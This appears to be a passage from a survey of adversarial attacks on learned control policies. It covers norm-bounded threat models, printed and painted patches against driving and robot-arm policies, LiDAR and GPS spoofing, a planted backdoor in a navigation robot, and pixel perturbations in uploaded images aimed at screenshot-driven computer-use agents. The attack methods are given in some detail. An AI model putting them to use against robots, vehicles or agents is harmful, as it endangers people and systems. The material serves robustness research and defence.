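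## The argument for attackers who act through the environment

Nearly all the attacks described so far need write access, and few of the people who will meet a robot, a self-driving car or a trading program have it. An argument against treating these attacks as security tests starts from that mismatch:

1. A security threat model should grant an attacker only what some plausible attacker could do.
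2. People and programs that share a world with an agent usually cannot write to its observations. They can only act.
3. Most of the altered observations that attackers find with write access are not attainable by acting.
4. So success with write access does not show that attackers who can only act would succeed.
5. Nor does resistance to attackers with write access show that attackers who can only act would fail.

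Gilmer and colleagues argue for the first premise, and *Adversarial Policies* argues for the second. The two conclusions concern what a test can show. They do not imply that attackers who can only act in the environment are harmless, and *Adversarial Policies* uses the argument to motivate a search for attacks they could carry out.

### What a plausible attacker can do

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers that defend classifiers against small perturbations and asked which real attackers those defences would stop. They distinguished five limits on an attacker's choice of input.

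| Limit on the attacker | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Changes to a given input that nobody could detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Any change to a given input that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match that must get past a copyright filter and stay watchable |
| Non-suspicious input | Any input that looks real to a person | A banned visitor who must fool both a face-recognition camera and the guards |
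| Content-constrained input | Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | A thief unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

An attacker may prefer a change that is hard to see, because it is easier to deny and may work longer before anyone notices. But an attacker who fails with an invisible change can try a visible one, so Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system for which the first row was the right model.

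Yet the rules used in well over fifty papers come closest to that row: the attacker receives a random input and may change it by at most ε in some norm. The papers often justified these rules with the example of a stop sign altered so slightly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing anything about machine learning. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows them over. Norms are also poor measures of what people notice. Moving a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but for most pictures it is a large change in every norm.

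Judged by appearance alone, a driver in the next lane or an opponent in Pong belongs in the last row of the table. Nobody requires the opponent's paddle to move naturally. The physical world or the rules of the game limit these attackers, and Gilmer and colleagues treat such limits separately from the five rows. The usual threat model therefore wrongly assumes that these attackers can set any pixel and that they cannot make large changes.

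A designer who accepts the premise can still assume that attackers know the policy well. Weights and training data can leak, and a defence that depends on secrecy then fails. But leaked weights do not let an attacker alter the policy's observations directly.

### Who can write to an observation

The evidence that outsiders lack write access consists mainly of examples, such as the trader and the road users described earlier. *Adversarial Policies* adds that other drivers cannot make a building disappear from a car's camera image. In *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, Gleave (2020), who co-wrote *Adversarial Policies*, calls such low-level access "rarely possible". *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) says the usual attack requires access to the policy's perception system, knowledge of how the policy was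 trained, and the ability to alter observations in real time while doing heavy computation.

None of these papers estimates how often attackers gain access to a system's software. The premise that they rarely do is easy to accept for cars, since thousands of strangers pass within view of a car's cameras and very few could reach its software. It is weaker for a program that receives its observations over a network.

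The third premise, that most altered observations are unattainable, can be checked by counting. The smallest perturbation that an 8-bit image can store is one grey level. If each of the 28,224 numbers in an Atari observation can go up by one level, go down by one or stay the same, the norm ball contains 3²⁸²²⁴, or about 10¹³⁴⁶⁶, observations (slightly fewer if some pixels are already black or white). The console's 128 bytes of memory can hold at most 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, different states. An observation combines eight screens, two for each of its four frames, so the game could produce at most about 10²⁴⁶⁶ observations, even if the eight screens could come from unrelated states. If all of these lay inside this one ball, they would make up about one in 10¹¹⁰⁰⁰ of the observations in it.

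Even fewer observations are attainable. A Pong opponent with three distinct moves can play its next ten turns in at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways.

An attacker needs only one harmful observation, so a policy is not safe just because such observations are rare. But an attack that follows the gradient is not limited to images the game can render, and the perturbation it finds will almost certainly produce an image that cannot occur in play.

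### Does a defence against a stronger attacker cover weaker ones?

It may seem enough to test a policy against an attacker who can write to its input, since a policy that withstands that attacker should also withstand one who can only move a paddle. Gilmer and colleagues use a similar principle to check others' work. A strictly more powerful attacker can copy anything a weaker one does, so a defence should never score better against the more powerful one. When a defence does, they call the result *hardness inversion* and treat it as a sign that the tests were incomplete.

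The principle holds only if the stronger attacker has all the options of the weaker one. An attacker who could replace the observation with anything would meet that condition, because it could show the victim whatever an opponent's moves would have shown. But no policy can do well against such an attacker, because the policy's observations would carry no information about the true state. Zhang and colleagues note that the problem can become trivial without a limit, so they restrict their adversary, using a norm ball in their experiments. That limit also excludes most of the observations an opponent's moves could produce.

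| | Inside the norm ball | Outside the norm ball |
|---|---|---|
| **Attainable by acting** | An opponent shifts its arm by one degree | An opponent falls over |
| **Not attainable by acting** | A faint pattern covers the whole frame | A different scene replaces the frame |

The norm ball and the attainable set overlap, but neither contains the other. A policy that resists every change in the ball may therefore still fail when the opponent falls over. A policy may also do well against every opponent yet fail when a faint pattern covers the frame. Resistance to every change in the ball guarantees resistance only to the attainable changes that are also in the ball (the top left cell).

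An opponent can push an observation outside the ball by moving a single joint. Zhang and colleagues set ε = 0.075 for the simulated robot Hopper, after scaling each observed quantity. Suppose, as is common, that one unit on this scale is one standard deviation of the quantity during training. In the two-robot contests of *Adversarial Policies*, each robot observes the positions of its opponent's joints. If the angle of the opponent's knee had a standard deviation of 30 degrees, an ε of 0.075 would allow changes of up to 2.25 degrees. An opponent that bent its knee by 60 degrees would change the observation by 2 units, about 27 times ε.

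Raising ε to 2 would not solve the problem, because the larger ball would include not only the bent knee but also observations in which the victim's own height, speed and joint angles were all wrong by two standard deviations. A robot could hardly keep its balance with such readings, and a policy trained on them would learn to ignore its sensors.

The two kinds of attack also call for different responses from the victim. An observation attack leaves the true state alone, so the best action stays the same, and regularised training appropriately discourages the policy from changing its action. When an opponent moves, the true state changes and the best action may change too. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) includes, among the known concerns about adversarial training, the danger that networks learn to ignore changes that matter.

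### Whether norm-trained policies resist other changes

Robustness to tiny changes could still carry over to large ones in practice, because training against tiny changes might lead a network to rely on sturdier features of its input. According to Gilmer and colleagues, this was the original hope. Goodfellow and colleagues had meant the norm ball as a toy problem that was easy to score, and expected its solutions to generalise.

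Gilmer and colleagues tested the best norm-ball defence for image classifiers of handwritten digits against an attacker who could change the background without limit while leaving the digit legible. The defended classifier got every picture wrong. Even drawing a line across the picture at a random angle needed a median of only six attempts to cause an error.

Korkmaz (2023) ran a similar comparison on Atari policies, between ordinary agents and agents trained with either the regularised method of Zhang and colleagues or the later method of Oikarinen and colleagues. Every policy faced the same image changes, none of which used gradients: brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, a rotation of a few degrees, a shift of a pixel or two, and a slight change of perspective. Korkmaz measured damage as the share of its score that an agent lost, counting scores from the lowest possible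 in the game.

The comparison was almost uninformative at fixed settings taken from tests on ordinary agents, because the loss in score was above 95% in 32 of 36 cases across two games, three kinds of agent and six kinds of change. Blur was the main exception. In BankHeist, it lowered the score by less than 1% for the agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method and by 98% for the ordinary agent.

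Korkmaz then varied the strength of some of the changes, and ordinary agents did better than adversarially trained ones over a wide range. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel removed nearly all of an adversarially trained agent's score but barely affected the ordinary agent's. If these numbers are 8-bit grey levels, as their size suggests, even the smallest is about three times the largest perturbation allowed in training.

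Earlier work by Korkmaz (2021), *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, offers a possible explanation. It computed the smallest perturbations that changed an agent's action and separated each into fine and coarse patterns. The perturbations for regularised agents contained less fine detail and more coarse variation than those for ordinary agents. A uniform change in brightness is the coarsest pattern possible, so the training may have shifted the agents' weakness to changes that the norm-ball tests did not cover.

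These experiments still altered the observation directly. Bumping a robot's camera or changing the lighting could produce similar images, but an opponent in Pong cannot rotate the screen.

The false scenes that Sun and colleagues generated with a diffusion model are a harder test. In Pong, norm-trained agents lost by about 21 points, as did the ordinary agent. In Freeway, the ordinary agent's score fell from 34 to 1, while the norm-trained agents scored between 10 and 20. In a driving simulator, they did worse than the ordinary agent, scoring 1 to 5 against its 10. It is debatable, though, how much these failures reveal about the networks. A policy given a convincing picture of an empty crossing *should* drive on, and no training on single images could enable it to detect that the picture was false.

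The closest test of carry-over to an attacker without write access comes from *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation*. It uses Overcooked, a game in which one policy controls two cooks who make and serve onion soup. Before play starts, the attacker may make up to three small changes, such as putting an onion or a dish on an empty counter. The attacker knows the policy's weights and chooses the objects that it expects to do the most harm. These are the average scores over six kitchen layouts:

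| How the agents trained | No attack | Random objects | Chosen objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, with extra practice | 374 | 46 | 18 |
| Norm-ball training, ε up to 1/255 | 248 | 64 | 44 |
| Starting from varied kitchens | 368 | 193 | 129 |
| Imitation of the original agent in altered kitchens, then varied starts | 418 | 249 | 164 |

Norm-ball training helped a little. Agents trained this way kept 18% of their score under attack, compared with 5% for ordinary agents, but they did worse than ordinary agents in one layout. The weak effect is unsurprising because the policy receives the kitchen as a stack of grids, where an onion on a counter typically turns a 0 into a 1, a change 255 times the largest allowed in training. Training in altered kitchens helped far more, though those agents had trained on the same kind of changes as in the test.

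Norm-ball training also lowered the score when there was no attack. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a simple way to weigh such a trade-off, which is to calculate how often an attacker would have to be present for the defended model to do better overall. With the averages above, the attacker would have to be present in 83% of games. That is a high threshold when there may never be an attacker, although this is one defence in one small game, and other norm-trained policies may do better.

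### When the attacker is inside the software

An attacker could still gain write access through the compromised software or network links described earlier. This narrows the argument but does not refute it, because the second premise covers only people who share a world with the agent, not intruders in the software.

An intruder in a robot's software might not bother with a small perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues suggest asking whether someone with the attacker's goal would choose this method over one that involves no machine learning. Drivers who want to avoid traffic cameras, for instance, can buy a clear spray that is supposed to make a number plate unreadable in photographs, so they don't need to compute a pattern that fools the plate reader. Similarly, the intruder could replace the camera frame with a blank one or command the robot's motors directly.

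An attacker with access to a camera may have two good reasons to deceive the policy with slightly altered frames rather than blank the camera or command the motors directly. First, a slightly altered frame may go unnoticed for weeks, while a blank one may trigger an alarm at once. Second, the camera and the motors may be on separate networks, so an intruder who has reached the camera may be able to control the motors only by deceiving the policy.

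Both answers justify studying attackers with write access, but they give little reason to limit those attackers to a norm ball. The false scenes of Sun and colleagues did more damage than large norm-bounded perturbations and were harder to notice by several measures, so an intruder who wanted to stay hidden would have little reason to prefer the perturbations. In Freeway, against a policy that cleans up its input before acting, a standard norm-bounded attack with ε = 15/255 left the score at 29, while the generated scenes cut it to about 11. On a standard scale of visual similarity to the true frames, where 1 means identical, the generated scenes scored 0.99 and the norm-bounded attack scored 0.75.

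Norm balls are also often a poor model of attackers with partial access. An intruder who controls a car's GPS unit can report any position on Earth but cannot alter any camera pixels, whereas the ℓ∞ ball describes an attacker who can change every input, but only slightly.

A norm ball does fit an intruder whose changes must pass a check with a fixed tolerance. Suppose a car compares its GPS position with an estimate from its wheels and rejects any reading that differs by more than two metres. If the estimate is accurate, an intruder who controls the GPS unit can shift the position by up to two metres without being rejected, so ε is two metres. Gilmer and colleagues allow for such cases, and say that work on norm-bounded attacks should be tied to a realistic one if it is found.

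### What norm-bounded tests are still good for

Zhang and colleagues treat the adversary as a stand-in for sensor error as well as an attacker. In their example, a car plans its route from GPS coordinates and hits a wall because the coordinates are slightly off. The premise about plausible attackers does not apply here, because nobody is attacking. Sensor errors often have a known limit, and a policy that withstands the worst error within that limit also withstands all the others, including steady errors and errors that affect several sensors together.

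Robustness to worst-case perturbations is also a pessimistic standard, because real sensor errors do not follow the policy's gradient. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, random errors reduced the ordinary Hopper agent's reward by 8%, while the strongest attack with the same budget reduced it by 77%. For Walker2d, the losses were 3% and 80%.

Using a single ε for every observed quantity also hides differences in how much sensors err and how much those errors matter. In *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, Chen, Liu and Katz (2026) added a constant error to one observed quantity at a time in a Hopper agent that normally earned a reward of 3,548. An error of 0.4 in the torso's angle made no difference, but the same error in its rotation speed cut the reward to 415.

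Their alternative is to fix a tolerable loss of reward, β, and look for the widest range of errors in each quantity that keeps the worst loss within β, whereas the usual test fixes ε and measures the loss. The ranges change from state to state, since a robot about to fall can tolerate less error than one standing steadily. An exact calculation is intractable, so they approximate the effect of small errors near each state with a quadratic formula, which gives narrower ranges where the policy is more sensitive. An engineer could compare these ranges with the known accuracy of each sensor.

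The method controlled losses fairly well in experiments but does not guarantee that they stay within β. The proven limit on the excess includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)³, which is a million when γ = 0.99.

Small perturbations can also help diagnose what a network relies on. In the 2021 work, Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and recorded how much the policy's resulting action lowered its own estimate of future reward. In BankHeist, the ordinary agent was sensitive to the fuel gauge, which makes sense because the player loses a life when the fuel runs out. In RoadRunner, the ordinary agent was most sensitive to a part of the screen its character can never enter. In Freeway, the ordinary agent's sensitive pixels lay where it plays, while the regularised agent's formed a regular grid with no obvious link to the game. A developer would want to know about such patterns even if no one could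 exploit them.

Korkmaz's 2024 method searches for a pattern that persists across many states. For each state, it calculates the input change that would most quickly turn the policy away from its preferred action, then finds the single direction that best summarises these changes. Agents trained with a certified defence still had such directions, but the directions differed from those of ordinary agents and fluctuated much more over time.

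The remaining use of norm-bounded attacks is to put a lower bound on fragility. A successful attack proves that the network can fail at least this badly on inputs at least this close to normal ones. An unsuccessful attack doesn't prove that the network is robust, because a better attack may exist. Gleave recommends attacking safety-critical policies before deployment for a similar reason, to establish a minimum for how exploitable they are. But that minimum applies only to attackers with the same access as the tester. Perturbing pixels shows how sharply the network can react to its input, but a tester who wants to learn what an opponent could exploit has to search the moves that the opponent can make.

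## Perturbations from placed objects, sensor interference and screens

An attacker who cannot write to a policy's input may still be able to put a computed pattern in front of its camera, for example by leaving a printed pattern on a table or painting one on a road. The resulting observation is attainable because it comes from a real scene, but the pattern can come from the same gradient calculations as an observation attack. It is an open question how much of the computed effect remains after the pattern is printed or painted, lit by its surroundings and captured through a lens.

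### From an image file to a printed pattern

An attacker who writes directly to the input controls the exact values the network receives, but a printed pattern reaches the network through a camera whose distance, angle and exposure the attacker does not set. At twice the distance, the pattern covers a quarter as many pixels and its fine detail blurs together. Lighting changes its brightness, the printer cannot reproduce every colour, and the camera adds noise.

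Patterns computed for a single image often stop working after a small change of viewpoint. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including such changes in the calculation. Their method, *expectation over transformation*, looks for a pattern that works on average over many simulated photographs:

$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\,|\,t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'),\, t(x))\big] < \epsilon$$

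The original surface colouring of an object is x, the altered colouring is x′, and the label the attacker wants is y*. Each transformation t turns a colouring into a picture from one angle, in one light, with one sample of noise. The attacker draws t from T, which covers a range of these conditions. The function d measures how different the pictures of x and x′ look, so ε limits the average difference between the pictures, not the difference between the colourings themselves.

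Suppose pattern A raises the log-probability of y* by 3 in one view and lowers it by 1 in each of four others, while pattern B raises it by 0.5 in all five. An attacker who optimises for the first view alone picks A, but one who uses expectation over transformation picks B, because the average change over the five views is 0.5 for B and −0.2 for A.

The gradient can pass through the simulated photograph because, for a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel is a weighted sum of the colours on the object's surface, plus a constant. For three-dimensional objects, Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over 40 views at each step, at least 8 of them new.

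"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" simulated objects intended for 3D printing under any rotation, with camera noise and brightness between half and double the normal level. It also added a separate error to each colour channel, because the printer's colours varied from one print to the next. This error could shift a channel by 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 38 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. That is 150 times the perturbation of 0.001 that halved many Atari scores, so a pattern as faint as the Atari one would probably be lost in the printer's colour errors.

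They then printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle by a standard image classifier, and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from many sides. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2, and the baseball an espresso in 59 and a baseball in 10. It had correctly labelled ordinary prints of both objects every time.

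This robustness requires a more visible pattern. In simulation, the average change per pixel was about a hundred times larger for three-dimensional objects seen from any side than for flat pictures rotated by up to 22.5 degrees. The method is also not guaranteed to work outside the simulated range. The camera distance in these experiments varied by only a fifth, whereas a road sign looks ten times as wide from 5 metres as from 50.

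Many later attacks drop the limit on visible change and use a *patch*, a bounded area that the attacker may fill with any colours. Patches are easy to see, but as noted earlier, few real attackers need an invisible change, although somebody may take down a strange poster next to a robot.

### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

The printed turtle misled a classifier, which is one component of a larger system. Suppose a car's sign reader accepts a label only when five consecutive frames agree on it. If each frame had the turtle's 82% chance of misleading the reader, independently of the others, the reader would accept the false label 37% of the time. At the baseball's 59%, it would do so 7% of the time. Real frames are far from independent, so the true rates could be much higher, but success on single photographs is not enough to predict what the car would do.

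A controller's actions also change what it sees next. A robot that drifts off course sees a scene it would not otherwise have seen, and may correct the error or make it worse. In a simple model that covers both cases, a painted mark pushes a car 5 cm sideways at each of 10 steps and then passes out of view. At every step, the car also responds to the offset it already has.

| Response to being off course | Offset when the mark passes out of view | Offset 10 steps later |
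|---|---|---|
| Removes 20% of the offset per step | 22 cm | 2 cm |
| Ignores the offset | 50 cm | 50 cm |
| Adds 10% to the offset per step | 80 cm | 207 cm |

The push is the same in all three rows. In the first row, someone who recorded only steering outputs would report ten successful perturbations, though a passenger might notice nothing. The last row can describe a policy that learned by imitating careful drivers, who never show it how to return from the wrong lane.

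### Lines painted on a simulated road

*Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) is an early study of this feedback. It used two policies that came with the driving simulator CARLA, both of which turn camera images directly into steering, throttle and braking. One had learned by imitating human drivers and the other by reinforcement learning. The attacker could only paint black lines on the road, which a human driver would take for skid marks or old roadworks.

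The attack needs neither the policy's weights nor a gradient. Boloor and colleagues described each pattern by a few numbers, such as the position and angle of each line, drove the simulated car over it and scored the result. Each run took 20 to 40 seconds, and a full search over two independent lines would have taken about 45 days for a single scenario, so they used *Bayesian optimisation*, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next pattern to try. They picked the first 400 patterns at random and the next 600 with the model.

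The results depended heavily on how each pattern was scored. One score was the sum of the steering angles, which should be large if the car veers to one side. On a straight road, 99% of the patterns found with that score left the car safe. The imitation policy could recover from a swerve because its designers had started some training runs from displaced positions, and the steering that brought the car back cancelled the steering that had moved it away. A second score added up the absolute differences from the steering in a run without lines, so the two movements could not cancel. The shares below are for patterns found with the second score.

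| Scenario | Entered the opposite lane | Left the road | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Straight road | 77.3% | 9.3% | 7.5% |
| Right turn | 100% | 99.2% | 95.2% |

These figures measure how well the search worked after its learning phase, not how often a stray skid mark would cause a crash. They still show that the effect depended on the scenario, since the same kind of line that caused a collision on a right turn usually did much less on a straight road. Boloor and colleagues examined the network's internal responses and suggest that it responded to the lines partly as if they were a kerb or barrier like those encountered in left turns, and steered left.

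Steering the car to a chosen place was much harder than making it crash. In the *hijacking* test, the car had to take the attacker's route through a junction without leaving its lane or hitting anything. At best, 25.9% of patterns made a car that should have turned right go straight. Only 1.4% made it turn left instead, and none made a car turn left when it should have gone straight.

All the experiments were run in a simulator, on two policies that are now old. The reinforcement-learning policy was easier to attack, but the imitation policy drove better and most of the study focused on it. The study therefore provides more evidence about imitation policies than about reinforcement-learning ones.

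### Patches against simulated robot arms

Much of the recent work on patches concerns robot arms controlled by *vision-language-action models*. These are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output arm movements. They are policies, although most learn mainly from recorded demonstrations rather than reinforcement learning. Researchers usually test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks grouped into Spatial, Object, Goal and Long.

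*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) and *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) both report results under the heading "physical", which is misleading because the robot in those tests was simulated. The heading refers to a model trained on recordings of real robots, which the attacker used to compute the patch.

The usual measure of attack success, the share of tasks that fail, also needs a baseline. Han and colleagues used this measure on OpenVLA, a widely studied model with public weights. OpenVLA failed 23.5% of tasks without any patch, 39.5% with an ordinary-looking picture of the same kind in view, and 86.0% with their computed patch. The picture alone therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase in failures. The attacker saw only the model's output actions, but needed about 200,000 queries to compute one patch.

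Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the fullest comparison of this kind in *One Patch, Many Policies*. They computed a single patch on a model called FastWAM and tested it, unchanged, on four others. The patch is a 25 cm square of 50 × 50 coloured cells, each 5 mm wide. It lies flat under the object the robot has to pick up, and the simulator shows it correctly from both of the robot's cameras, including where an object hides part of it. Each percentage below is the share of 400 attempts in which the robot completed its task, and the last column covers three fixed places on the tabletop.

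| Policy | No patch | Random patch under the object | Computed patch under the object | Computed patch elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% | 76.0–85.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% | 80.3–91.3% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% | 76.8–88.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% | 75.3–86.3% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% | 50.0–77.0% |

The computed patch did far more harm than random colours in the same place on the four models that the attacker had no access to, so the computation matters. The position matters too, because on FastWAM random colours under the object did more damage than the computed patch anywhere else on the table. In the Spatial group, FastWAM completed 98% of tasks with no patch, 55% with random colours and 58% with this computed patch, so the computation did not increase the damage there.

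The attacker could also choose what went wrong by choosing where to put the patch. Six of the tasks involve moving two objects. When Liu and colleagues put the patch under the second object, the five policies together succeeded in only 10 of 300 attempts. In 253 of the 290 failures, the robot had already handled the first object correctly. This control is cruder than choosing the robot's movements, but it may be enough for someone who wants a robot to mishandle a particular item.

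Results on transfer may also disagree because the patches were placed differently and computed on different models. *When Robots Obey the Patch* computed patches on OpenVLA and placed them where they would not cover any object. Success fell from 98% to 6% on a close relative of OpenVLA, but only from 92% to 86% on π0, which has a different design. When Liu and colleagues used the same method to recompute patches on FastWAM and placed them under the objects, π0's success fell from 93% to 49%.

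It is less clear whether long tasks are easier to disrupt because errors have more time to build up. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) computed each patch from only the first frames of a task. When they used 30 frames, OpenVLA failed 73.8% of Spatial tasks and 86.6% of Long ones. They suggest that the short, tightly constrained movements in Spatial tasks let the robot correct small deviations before the end. But even without a patch, OpenVLA failed 15.3% of Spatial tasks and 46.3% of Long ones in Han and colleagues' tests. If the same rates apply here, the patch ruined about 69% of the Spatial attempts that would otherwise have succeeded and 75% of the Long ones, a small difference.

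A patch from an older method, tested under the same conditions, often pushed the arm off its path briefly, but the arm then recovered and finished the task. Wang and colleagues designed their own patch to prevent this recovery by making the arm turn sharply. In the first frame after the patch appeared, the arm's direction typically changed by 30 to 60 degrees.

### Printed patches and real arms

Several groups have now tested printed patches on real robots. Wang and colleagues mounted an 18 cm printed square on a stand facing the overhead camera of an industrial arm controlled by OpenVLA. They ran each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports three tasks on a PiPER tabletop arm, with 100 trials per condition and a camera whose position varied between trials. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) placed an adversarial object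 in front of an Aloha robot and tested two policies, RDT and π0.

| Test | Success without the attack | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, bottle into a pot | 72% | 12% |
| Wang and colleagues, toy from one bowl to another | 58% | 8% |
| *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, average of three tasks | 72% | 23% |
| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, grabbing a roller, RDT | 55% | 23% |
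| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, grabbing a roller, π0 | 76% | 36% |
| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, adjusting a bottle, RDT | 65% | 28% |
| *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, adjusting a bottle, π0 | 72% | 35% |

These are large effects on tasks the robots actually attempted, and the attacker had no write access to their observations. Wang and colleagues did not run the same trials with an ordinary printed square, so part of the drop may come from having a bright board in the workspace. In simulation, a random or ordinary patch lowered success rates by about 5 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and the position. The success rate of Wang and colleagues' robot fell 60 points on one task and 50 on the other, so the computed pattern probably caused most of the drop.

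Han and colleagues used a different check on a real Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread into a basket. The arm stopped when they put the printed patch in view, carried on when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. This rules out a coincidental fault, but the demonstration gives no failure rate.

Making a robot do a different task is harder than making it fail. *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) tests a patch on the wall meant to make a small robot arm pick up a watch when told to pick up a toy bee. Earlier methods computed the patch from the views an unattacked robot would have, but a working patch changes where the robot goes and therefore what it sees. The new method keeps recomputing what the robot should do from the positions it reaches under attack. The robot took the watch in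 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 for an older type of patch. With so few trials, two equally good attacks would differ by at least this much about a quarter of the time, so the results on the real arm are only weak evidence that the closed-loop calculation helps.

Additional training can restore much of the performance lost to a known patch. *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* reports that a printed patch cut the original model's success rate to 23%, while the retrained model succeeded in 65% of trials under the same patch. That result does not cover a new patch computed against the retrained model, which a persistent attacker would try next.

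The attackers in these experiments knew a lot about the models they attacked. Wang and colleagues' method requires the victim model's internal attention maps, which show which parts of the image the model weighs most. This access is realistic for OpenVLA, which anyone can download, but less so for a company's private model, unless patches made using another model also work on it. All the robots were indoor arms working on small objects, and none of these experiments put a computed pattern in front of a moving car on a real road.

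### Interference at the sensor

An attacker can also interfere with the sensor instead of changing the scene. In the notation used earlier, the observation becomes o = h(s, u), where u is the signal the attacker sends to the sensor. This amounts to partial write access to the observation without entering the software. The attacker chooses u, but the physics of the sensor limits which values of o can result.

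LiDAR measures distance by sending out a laser pulse and timing the echo. Light travels about 30 cm in a nanosecond and has to go both ways, so an echo that arrives 10 nanoseconds late makes a surface appear 1.5 metres farther away. An attacker who fires a laser at the sensor could in principle create points where there is no surface. But a timing error of one nanosecond would move such a point by 15 cm, and the pulse has to hit a sensor that may be both turning and travelling.

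A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Delaying all the signals equally would change only the receiver's estimate of the time. To change the position, a false transmitter has to reproduce the combination of delays that a receiver at the false location would receive. An attacker who manages this can set the reported position quite precisely, but the position is only a few of the numbers the policy observes.

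A light shone into a camera can change thousands of pixels at once but gives an attacker little control over any one of them. Optical blur and automatic exposure spread the effect, so the attacker can't reproduce a pattern computed pixel by pixel. For all three kinds of access, the set of perturbations an attacker can produce doesn't resemble a norm ball.

The level at which such an attack is tested matters as much here as it does for patches. If a LiDAR on a laboratory bench reports a phantom wall, the test shows that the sensor accepts the false signal. An object detector may then discard the wall because it appears in only one scan. Even if the detector keeps it, the vehicle may brake, swerve or ignore it, and only a test of the whole vehicle can show which. The printed turtle was tested at the second level, on recognition software alone. The road lines and printed patches were tested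 at the third level, on whole systems, the lines in simulation and the patches on real arms.

### Control of the camera but not of the other sensors

Many robots combine a camera with other sensors, and an attacker who places a picture in a room usually controls only what the camera sees. A print on the floor does not change a laser scanner's readings. An experiment on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, illustrates the difficulty this causes for the attacker. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained navigation policies by reinforcement learning on a camera image and 36 distances from a laser scanner. In their training-time attack, the attacker plants a *backdoor* by tampering with some of the training data, so that the finished policy drives normally until it sees a certain printed patch and then turns, stops or drives into an obstacle.

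The policy receives the same patch with different laser readings depending on where the robot is. The real robot carried out the planted behaviour in 43.4% of trials when the attacker trained the backdoor with one fixed pattern, and in 83.5% when the attacker used a family of patterns. The rates for three earlier methods ranged from 21.3% to 57.0%. These rates do not indicate how an untampered policy would respond to a patch, because the attacker had trained this one to respond with the planted behaviour.

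For attacks on untampered policies, a second sensor helps only if the system compares its readings with those of the first. If a laser scanner detects a clear path while the camera shows a wall, the mismatch suggests an attack, but a network trained on matching readings may still act on the camera image. A second camera doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, success still fell by 14.3% to 18.6% when the adversarial object was visible to only one of the robot's cameras.

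### Pictures on a screen

Some software agents operate a computer through a model that, at each step, receives a screenshot and an instruction and responds with a click or some typing. The agent's environment consists largely of image files, many of which strangers supply as profile pictures, product photographs and advertisements. These files reach the agent without being printed or photographed. If the website stores the picture unchanged and the browser shows it at full size, the screenshot contains the same pixel values the attacker uploaded.

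This removes one of the main objections to small perturbations, because a change of one grey level, which no printer could reproduce reliably, can be stored in an ordinary image file and is preserved on the screen. The attacker still cannot alter the agent's input outside the picture, but within it they can produce almost any perturbation in the norm ball, except those that require values between grey levels, which an attack does not need.

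A picture that covers a small part of the screen can still supply many inputs. Suppose a 300 × 300 pixel picture appears on a 1920 × 1080 screen, and the agent's software halves the width and height of the screenshot. The picture then takes up 4.3% of the view and supplies 150 × 150 × 3 = 67,500 numbers, more than twice as many as an entire Atari observation. By the linear argument for the fast gradient sign method, that is enough for tiny changes to add up, though their effect on the output depends on how much weight the model gives to that part of the screen.

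Screenshots still undergo some processing. Software that halves a screenshot's width and height typically averages blocks of 2 × 2 pixels, so the attacker would make each block uniform. If the user scrolls by a single pixel, the blocks no longer line up and part of the pattern cancels out. But there are only four possible alignments, two in each direction, and the attacker can optimise the pattern over all four with the method that Athalye and colleagues used for lighting and angles. Window sizes and zoom levels add more cases, but the attacker can reproduce all these digital operations exactly on another computer, unlike the lighting in a stranger's kitchen.

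A website may also compress the pictures it receives. Compression discards faint detail first, so it should hinder a small perturbation more than a bold one. It gives little protection against bold patches. When Wang and colleagues compressed every image before their simulated robot's model received it, the failure rate fell from 81.0% to 79.2%. Blurring the images instead lowered it to 80.2%.

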